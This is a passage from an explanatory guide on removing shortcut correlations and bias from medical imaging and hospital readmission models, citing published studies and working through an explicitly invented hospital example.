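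*Disentanglement* splits the network's internal features into two parts, one for the diagnosis and one for the trait, and penalises the network when one part carries information about the other. The penalty can be *distance correlation*, which is high when images that are close together in one part are also close together in the other. It can also be *mutual information*, which measures how much one part reveals about the other, but an additional network has to estimate it.

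Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods with rebalancing in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In one experiment, networks detected fluid around the lungs in images from CheXpert. The team selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them, then tested the networks on CheXpert's standard test set and on a set with the opposite pattern. The table also shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

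| Method | AUC, standard test | AUC, opposite pattern | Sex recognised | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

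Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the 3 to 5 point variation between repeated training runs. Rebalanced networks still encoded sex to some extent but no longer relied on it much, so an analyst who cares only about the predictions may not need the more complicated methods.

Disentanglement did help on retinal scans to which the team had applied an artificial filter as a shortcut. On scans with the opposite pattern, distance correlation combined with rebalancing reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone, although the 0.90 figure varied by 9 points between runs.

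All of these results depend on the strength of the correlation. On the retinal scans, the methods helped little until roughly 90% of the training images followed the pattern. Natural differences in disease rates between men and women are rarely that large, but datasets assembled from several sources can be just as skewed, as the early COVID-19 ones were.

Removing one shortcut may leave others. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) selected X-rays in which both sex and age were strongly tied to fluid around the lungs. On images with the opposite pattern, a model trained the ordinary way was right 42.6% of the time. A method that removed only one of the two shortcuts averaged 51.0%. The team's new method removed both and reached 70.4%, about the same as rebalancing the training data for both (70.3%). In a similar experiment with brain scans, rebalancing by repeating the rare images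 more than tripled the size of the training set and slowed training. The new method and rebalancing both require the analyst to name every shortcut in advance.

### Learn from a small clean dataset

Even if nobody can label the shortcut in thousands of images, researchers may still be able to assemble a few hundred images without it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a *teacher* network on a fifth of their data, chosen to be without the shortcut. They then trained a *student* network on the remaining images, which contained the shortcut. The student had to predict the labels and also match the teacher's predictions at several internal layers.

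The task was to detect collapsed lungs, and the shortcut was a small square that the team added to the X-rays. When the square followed the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, an ordinary network's detection rate was 91 percentage points higher if the square was where the training pattern predicted it. The gap was 98 points with GroupDRO and 95 with Just Train Twice, which trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the images it got wrong. With the teacher, the gap was 9 points.

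The student also did well on X-rays from a different hospital. After training on data in which the square matched the diagnosis perfectly, it had an AUC of 0.76 there, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary network and 0.74 for one trained on images without squares. Training the student to match only the teacher's final answer worked much less well than training it to match the internal layers too.

The comparison somewhat favours the teacher, because the team ran the rival methods with their recommended settings instead of tuning them to these data. An added square is also much easier to exclude from a clean dataset than a patient's age or a scanner's contrast setting. The student's results became noticeably worse when the square appeared in only 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs. Whoever selects the clean images should therefore remove the most obvious shortcuts first, such as drains,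 logos and markers.

Nadir's team tried *contrastive training*, which teaches a network to produce similar internal features for chosen pairs of images. Their version puts the most emphasis on pairs of X-rays from the same patient with the same diagnosis, one with a device and one without. These X-rays differ in little else, so the network has to learn features that don't depend on the device. The method reached 73.0% accuracy in the worst-performing group of chest X-rays, two percentage points better than simple weighting of the same starting features. A hospital without machine learning specialists would lose little accuracy by using weighting instead.

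### Do corrections carry over to other hospitals?

Yang's team trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, using ordinary training and five alternatives that included resampling, GroupDRO and adversarial training. They tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably.

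The team looked at 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In five, networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps at other hospitals. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston went with smaller gaps elsewhere, but only weakly. So for half of the combinations, a network's fairness in Boston was a poor or misleading guide to its fairness at other hospitals.

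For example, a network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality wrongly cleared ill men and ill women there about equally often. At another hospital, in Boston, the rate of false all-clears rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The move between hospitals created this gap, so no correction at Stanford could have been based on it.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a network using only data from the home hospital. Choosing the network that encoded the least about the patient's characteristics led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the home hospital. Of the training methods, adversarial training did best on average.

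Later work has partly explained why fairness fails to carry over. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, distinguish two aims that earlier studies often mixed up. A method can make a model's internal features for men as a group look like those for women, or it can do this separately for people with the disease and people without it.

Suppose a new hospital has more ill men than the old one, but the disease looks the same on X-rays. The match between all men and all women then breaks because the men's group contains more ill people, but the separate matches still hold. The team confirmed this in simulations with non-medical data. When the difference in outcome rates between groups grew, a model with separate matches kept a small gap in error rates (0.05 before and 0.03 after). Hospitals differ in how common diseases are in each group,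 but also in their scanners and labels, which the team did not vary.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) applied a fairness correction to a vision-language model that describes chest X-rays. The correction reduced gaps between age groups and between genders on the Boston collection and on PadChest, a Spanish one, and the model performed about as well overall as the best competing model. This is encouraging, but results from two collections aren't enough to overturn Yang's result. A hospital should treat a fairness correction as untested until it has tried the correction on its own patients.

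### When removal does harm

Removing a trait can make a model worse if the trait is linked to the disease itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model that ignored sex would overestimate the risk for men and underestimate it for women.

The damage has a mathematical minimum. If a model flags the same share of patients in two groups, Parikh's team notes, its error rates must satisfy:

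error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ difference in disease rates

Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have a disease, and the model has to flag 20 of each. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly, it flags all 10 ill women and 10 healthy ones but misses 10 ill men, so a third of the ill men go untreated. The error rate is 10% in each group, and the two rates add up to the difference in disease rates, 20 percentage points.

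Making all men's features look like all women's puts the model in this position. In Dutch census data, it increased the gap in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. For chest X-rays, Parikh's team left out half of the women with fluid in the lungs, to make the disease rates more different, and then removed information about sex. The gap in error rates fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the AUC barely changed, but calibration became less equal: the difference between the sexes in how far predicted risks were from the real rates grew from 1 to 10 percentage points.

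Matching the features separately for ill and healthy people did better on the same X-rays, with an error gap of 0.02 and a calibration difference of 7 points. But this method can hide differences in severity. If women reach the hospital with more advanced disease than men, matching the features of ill women and ill men makes a severe case in a woman look like a milder case in a man.

Parikh's warnings and Yang's preference for networks that encode less are compatible. No method in Parikh's study removed all the unwanted information. On the X-rays, new classifiers could still recognise sex from the corrected features with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods, too, removed only part of the information. It is therefore sensible to reduce encoded information that the diagnosis doesn't need, and to stop when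 calibration or accuracy begins to worsen.

A correction can also close a gap by making results worse for the group that had better ones, which researchers call *levelling down*. If a model finds 90% of cases in men and 80% in women, lowering the rate for men to 80% closes the gap but doesn't help women. In the *FairLLaVA* comparison, several general-purpose models had small gaps between groups but performed much worse overall than the leading models. Because analysts can't detect levelling down from the size of the gap alone, they should report each group's results before and after the correction. Levelling down might be defensible if it brought another benefit, such as fewer false alarms for everyone, but a smaller gap is not enough to justify it.

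### Repeat the test that found the problem

To check that the correlation is gone, the analyst should repeat the test that exposed it, using data from outside the hospital that supplied the training images. If the analyst found the problem by scoring the network separately on collapsed lungs with and without drains, the corrected network should be scored the same way. If swapping a marker changed the prediction, the analyst should swap it again. A better overall AUC cannot replace this test, because the network may still rely on the correlation.

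The outside data must include enough patients who were at risk. With 50 untreated collapsed lungs, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200, the margin is between 5 and 6 points. The analyst should also repeat the correction with several random seeds, because a single network may pass the check by luck.

The test has to use the threshold at which the hospital will act. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a network from the NIH hospital on X-rays from Stanford. For fluid in the lungs, its AUC stayed above 0.82, but with the threshold chosen at the NIH it found only 0.8% of cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. If the hospital adjusts the threshold on its own patients, it needs a separate group of patients for the final test.

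Finally, the analyst should rerun the other tests that the original network passed. DeGrave's team warned that a network can switch to a different shortcut when it loses the first, so one that no longer uses drains might start using the electrodes on the patient's chest. If the old gap returns at the outside hospital, or a new one appears, more adjustment on the same training data is unlikely to help. The hospital then needs X-rays of untreated patients from more places, and it should not use the network to rule out a collapsed lung until it has them.

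## The procedure applied to one hospital model

The hospital in this example and its figures are invented, but the studies cited are real. The hospital discharges 10,000 adults a year. About 1,000 of them return unplanned within 30 days, and another 100 or so go to a different hospital. The hospital can pay for 1,000 places in a follow-up programme, in which a nurse phones patients two days after discharge, visits them at home and checks their medicines. A model scores every patient on the day of discharge, and the highest-scoring tenth get the places.

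### Purpose and label

The hospital first writes down how it will use the score. Patients with a high score get a nurse, and everyone else gets a discharge letter and their usual appointments. Nobody may use the score for anything else.

The plan assumes that the patients most likely to return will benefit most from a nurse. To test this, the hospital assigns 100 of the places each year by lot among the 200 patients closest to the cut-off, whose risks are almost the same. If a nurse lowers the risk of readmission from 25% to 17%, the hospital would need about four years of lots to detect the effect reliably.

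The first version of the label counts only patients who return to the same hospital, so it misses people who go elsewhere and people who should come back but don't. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, show how such gaps can mislead. They tested common readmission models on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In Maryland, a simple score called LACE wrongly flagged 16% of the Black patients who were not readmitted, compared with 11% of the white patients. The rates were 15% for poorer patients and 11% for richer ones.

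Black and poor patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, and Wang's team suspects that some of the "false positives" needed to return and did not, or returned somewhere the data did not cover. These figures therefore do not necessarily mean that hospitals waste places on these patients. Part of the gap also arises because readmission was more common among Black patients (12.8% against 11.1%), and a single cut-off flags more people in a higher-risk group, including more who do not return.

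The invented hospital therefore obtains regional records and counts unplanned readmissions to any hospital. It tracks deaths within 30 days separately, so that it does not count them as successes.

### Earlier admissions

Patients with at least two admissions in the past year have a 22% readmission rate, compared with 8% for the rest. Those admissions all ended before the current stay began, so there is no leakage. The association also appears at a second hospital and within groups of patients with the same main diagnosis.

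The count may also be less complete for some patients than for others. The physician Marshall Chin says in the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* that poorer patients often split their care between hospitals, so each hospital holds only part of their history. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* cites a study of asthma models in which 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the better-off children.

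The invented hospital compares its own count of patients' earlier admissions with the regional records. It has missed 10% of earlier admissions among patients from the richest fifth of areas and 30% among those from the poorest fifth. It keeps earlier admissions as a predictor but switches to the regional count. Otherwise, a patient with one admission at this hospital and two elsewhere would be scored as if they had only one.

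### A ward code and frailty

Patients with a certain ward code in their records are readmitted about twice as often as others. The ward specialises in older people, so the analyst suspects that the code is a proxy for frailty. Nurses have assessed the frailty of 2,000 patients, half of whom have the code.

| | Frail patients | Readmitted | Other patients | Readmitted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
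| With the code | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 10 (5%) | 17% |
| Without the code | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 8% |

The crude rates are 17% with the code and 8% without it, but frail patients have a 20% risk and other patients a 5% risk whether or not they have the code. The code therefore adds nothing to a model that includes frailty. Ranking these patients by the code alone would put 200 people with a 5% risk ahead of 200 frail people with a 20% risk, so the hospital replaces the code with the frailty assessment.

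Real data would not match this neatly. With these numbers, the difference between frail patients with and without the code has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the ward could still have a modest effect of its own.

If nobody has recorded frailty, the best remedy is to start recording it. A nurse can complete a short frailty scale at admission, and the hospital can retrain the model once it has enough assessments. Until then, the hospital could estimate frailty from existing records. *Identifying Frail Patients by Using Electronic Health Records in Primary Care* describes a test of this on 184 people over 65. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, a risk score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates from its records, identified frailty with an AUC of 0.736, judged against a 40-item assessment.

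That is no better than the ward code. In the invented data, 80% of frail patients have the code and 80% of the others don't, which gives the code an AUC of 0.80 for frailty. Replacing the code with an estimate from the records could therefore make the model worse. The hospital should assess frailty in a random sample of a few hundred patients, compare the code and the estimate, and use the better one, or both, for now.

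The ward code can stay in the model only as long as the ward keeps admitting the same kind of patient. Suppose the hospital reorganises and frail patients now make up half of each group, with and without the code. Both groups then have a readmission rate of 12.5%, but the old model still predicts 17% for patients with the code and 8% for those without.

Some assessments will be missing even after nurses start doing them. The model should not treat a blank as "not frail", since the sickest patients may be the hardest to assess. For patients without an assessment, the hospital can use the version of the model that includes the stand-in.

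### A blood test ordered at night

Patients who had a blood test ordered between midnight and 6 am during their stay have a readmission rate of 15%, compared with 9% for other patients. Doctors probably order tests at these hours because they are worried about a patient, and knowing this may still be useful to follow-up nurses who have not met the patient.

The analyst trains the model with and without the hour of the test. The AUC is 0.716 with the hour and 0.715 without it, so the hour adds almost nothing. On two wards where staff draw everyone's blood at 5 am, patients with a night-time test are no more likely to return than other patients. The hour would therefore mislead if more wards adopted the 5 am round. The hospital drops the hour and keeps the test results.

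### Missed appointments

Patients who missed at least two outpatient appointments in the past year have a 16% readmission rate, compared with 9% for the rest. Ill people have more appointments to miss, so the analyst compares patients with similar illnesses and the same number of bookings. This narrows the gap, with rates of 13% and 10%. Staff then phone 100 of the patients who missed appointments. Forty mention transport, and 25 mention work or caring for a relative.

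The hospital keeps the predictor, measured as the share of booked appointments that the patient missed. This programme uses it to offer home visits to people who struggle to reach the clinic. It could do harm if a surgeon used it to turn away "unreliable" patients, so the hospital forbids that use in the written record.

A place in the programme helps only if the nurse reaches the patient. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar programme at UC Davis Health in California. Some patients there said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began varying the time of their calls. The invented hospital should also call at different times of day, and it should count the patients its nurses speak to as well as those who get a place.

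### Need for an interpreter

The 500 patients who need an interpreter appear to do better than the rest. Of these, 35 (7%) returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on this label would give them lower scores.

No one on the team can explain why needing an interpreter would protect a patient, so the analyst checks the label against regional records. Another 20 of the 500 patients who needed an interpreter went to a different hospital, which raises their rate to 11%. Only 1% of the other patients went elsewhere, and their rate is also 11%. Needing an interpreter had appeared protective because the label missed patients who went to other hospitals. Deaths within 30 days also do not differ noticeably between the groups.

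With the corrected label, the need for an interpreter does not improve the prediction, and the hospital leaves it out of the score. Language can also act as a proxy for national origin, a protected characteristic under American law. The hospital still uses the information to book interpreters, because a nurse who phones without one may not be able to help. With only 500 patients in this group, the 11% has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, so the analyst will check the group again every year.

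### Postcode

The hospital leaves postcode until last because the frailty assessments and the regional admission counts may capture some of what postcode was predicting. It replaces postcode with a published deprivation score for the area, because a raw postcode would let the model learn a separate weight for each neighbourhood, and those weights could reflect the residents' race more than their poverty.

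The poorest fifth of areas account for 2,000 of the 10,000 discharges. Patients from these areas get 300 of the 1,000 places when the model includes the deprivation score and 240 when it doesn't.

This happens because poverty affects recovery in ways that no other predictor records, such as a cold flat or having nobody to collect a prescription. Patients from the poorest areas have a readmission rate of 14%, which the model predicts correctly with the deprivation score but underestimates at 12% without it. Dropping the score therefore makes these patients less likely to get a nurse through the programme, although their needs are unchanged.

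Dropping it moves 60 places to patients from other areas. Suppose that 15 of the 60 patients who lose a place would be readmitted without a nurse, as would 12 of the 60 who gain one. If a nurse prevents a third of readmissions, the poorest areas have five more readmissions a year and the other areas have four fewer, so the hospital has only one more overall. The choice is therefore mainly about who gets the help.

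Research on heart disease supports keeping the deprivation score. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* (Kimenai and Shah, 2024) describes a comparison of three risk scores. The two that ignored deprivation persistently underestimated risk in the most deprived areas, while Scotland's ASSIGN score, which includes it, performed well in all areas. Gupta's team found a similar problem in the UC Davis model, which predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. It underestimated risk for patients from deprived areas relative to those from better-off ones.

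There are also good reasons to drop it. Kimenai and Shah acknowledge that an area score often doesn't match a person's own circumstances. Areas also change, so the score needs regular updating. It may be possible to measure the patient's health directly instead. The UK study *Social deprivation and morbidity and mortality after surgery* attributes the worse outcomes of patients from deprived areas to poorer health before the operation, and finds no case for adding deprivation to surgical risk models. Even a published deprivation score can act as a proxy for race, which brings legal risks.

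The best-known warning against using postcodes in a model comes from Chin's hospital. Analysts there wanted to predict which patients could go home early and give them a case manager to clear obstacles to their discharge. Adding the postcode made the model more accurate. But patients from poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the case managers would have gone mostly to richer, whiter patients. The analysts were horrified and worked with the hospital's equity committee to change how they develop models.

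Postcode predicts worse outcomes for poor patients in both hospitals. In Chicago, a worse forecast meant less help for the patient, whereas in the invented programme it means more. Although the Chicago case is a strong argument against using postcode in that hospital, it is therefore a weak argument against using it in the invented programme.

The invented hospital keeps the deprivation score for one year. During that year, nurses ask patients at discharge whether they live alone, can get to a pharmacy and have heating. If a model that uses those answers instead of the deprivation score predicts 14% for the poorest areas, the hospital can remove the score.

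Another hospital could reasonably drop the postcode at once, because its lawyers object or because patients dislike being judged by their address. It could then set aside 60 places for patients whom ward staff refer because of poor housing or isolation. Those places may not reach the same people, since busy staff will not notice every need. Chin suggests adjusting the cut-off for different groups to even out the allocation, but a lower cut-off for poor areas would mean using the postcode again.

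### The six decisions

| Correlation | Finding (readmission rates) | Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | 22% with two or more, 8% without | Compare the count with regional records | Real, but the hospital's count misses 30% in the poorest areas | Keep, with the regional count |
| Ward code | 17% with the code, 8% without | Compare patients of equal frailty | No difference | Replace with a frailty assessment |
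| Blood test at night | 15% with, 9% without | Train with and without the hour; check wards with a 5 am round | Adds 0.001 to the AUC; no link on those wards | Drop the hour, keep the results |
| Missed appointments | 16% with two or more, 9% without | Compare patients with equal illness and bookings; ask them why | 13% against 10%; transport is the main reason | Keep, only for offering help |
| Need for an interpreter | 7% with, 10% without | Add readmissions elsewhere | 11% in both groups | Leave out of the score; use it to book interpreters |
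| Postcode | 14% in the poorest areas, about 10% elsewhere | Remove it and count places | The poorest fifth falls from 300 places to 240 | Keep as a deprivation score for one year |

After making these changes, the analyst retrains the model and checks its calibration for each group on a second hospital's patients.

### The written record

Two published standards list most of what the hospital should write down. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives 27 items that any report of a clinical prediction model should include. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations on data, 18 for people who assemble datasets and 11 for people who use them. The table shows the entries that matter most here.

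| Entry | What the hospital writes | Where the standards ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A high score brings a nurse; no other use | TRIPOD+AI 3b |
| Label | Readmission to any hospital, and why the first version misled | TRIPOD+AI 8a; STANDING Together 1.3f |
| Predictors | How and when staff record each one | TRIPOD+AI 9b |
| Stand-ins | The deprivation score, and what it stands in for | STANDING Together 2.2c |
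| Missing data | How much is missing in each group, and what the model does without a frailty assessment | TRIPOD+AI 11 and 27a; STANDING Together 1.3c |
| Results by group | Performance with margins of error | TRIPOD+AI 23a; STANDING Together 2.2d |
| Risks after release | Who watches which groups, and how | STANDING Together 2.4a |

A hospital could complete every entry and still have a bad model. Collins and colleagues point out that their checklist does not assess quality. Alderman and colleagues ask for a considered statement on each point instead of a yes or no, and they consider it a strength when a dataset's limitations are described openly.

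Neither standard requires a separate entry for every correlation, so the hospital should add the table of decisions to its record. Each row should give the date, the names of the people who decided, any disagreement and the event that would reopen the question. The table should also include rejected predictors, because otherwise a new analyst may notice in two years that night-time blood tests predict readmission and put them back in the model.

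The record should also include where the hospital keeps its data on race, which the model does not use. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more useful for auditing a model than as a predictor.

### When to reopen a decision

The VA's CAN score, which predicts which veterans will go into hospital or die within 90 days, shows how a model can deteriorate after release. Its developers trained version 2.5 on 2016 data, and the VA introduced it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tracked its performance in more than 7 million veterans. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,288 more false positives. The AUC remained stable, but the predicted risks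 became inaccurate for the patients at highest risk.

Almost all of the decline came after the December 2018 scores and coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of it probably reflects a drop in hospital admissions rather than a worse ranking of patients. Hospital admission or death became about a fifth less common, falling from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share of flagged patients who were admitted or died also fell by about a fifth. In both years, the score flagged about 48% of the patients who were admitted or died. Some of the "false positives" may have been ill people who stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

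Kolla's team also found large shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, including hospital admissions, office visits, telephone consultations and blood results. Retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the deterioration, so an analyst can't assume that an input caused the deterioration just because it changed at the same time.

Three kinds of event should reopen a decision at the invented hospital:

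- *New equipment or a new coding system.* A new scanner or laboratory analyser can change the measurements that the model receives, and new codes can change who appears to have a disease. The analyst should run the old and new systems side by side on the same patients before switching.
- *Changed treatment or routines.* If the hospital begins treating some patients at home instead of admitting them, earlier admissions will no longer mean the same thing. A reorganisation of the wards reopens the decision on the ward code if it is still in use.
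- *Calibration drifting in one group.* The analyst compares predicted and actual readmissions separately for the poorest areas, patients who need an interpreter, each racial group and each sex.

The size of a group determines how often the analyst can check it. In a typical quarter, the hospital discharges 125 patients who need an interpreter and expects about 14 of them to be readmitted, but chance alone could easily produce 20 readmissions. Over a full year it expects 55, and 69 or more would be a warning. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examines a network with two mainly rural satellite hospitals. Small hospitals may need to pool their data to check a group at all.

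If the programme works, the model will also appear to overestimate risk, especially in the groups with the most places. The hospital should therefore check calibration on patients without a place. The annual lots also help, because the patients who lose are close to the cut-off and their outcomes show what happens there without a nurse.

When the model drifts, Kolla and colleagues recommend *recalibration* for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing the model. If it adjusts everyone's risk in the same way, the patients stay in the same order, so the same people would get the 1,000 places. To change who gets a nurse, the hospital has to retrain the model or correct one group's risks separately.

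Either kind of update can help one group more than another. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) checked models of complications after 1.7 million operations on veterans every quarter for ten years. In the readmission model, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened, and recalibrating the model for the whole population returned the gap to about its original size. In the pneumonia model, a gap opened between Black and white patients, and recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close it. The recalibrated readmission model also identified a smaller share of the patients who were later readmitted than it had at the start.

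The invented hospital should therefore compare each group's results before and after every update, and count the places each group would gain or lose. If the update takes places from the poorest areas, the team should reconsider its decision on postcode. Until it has decided, the previous version should stay in use if its risk estimates are still roughly right for every group. If they are not, ward staff can choose the patients themselves for a few weeks.
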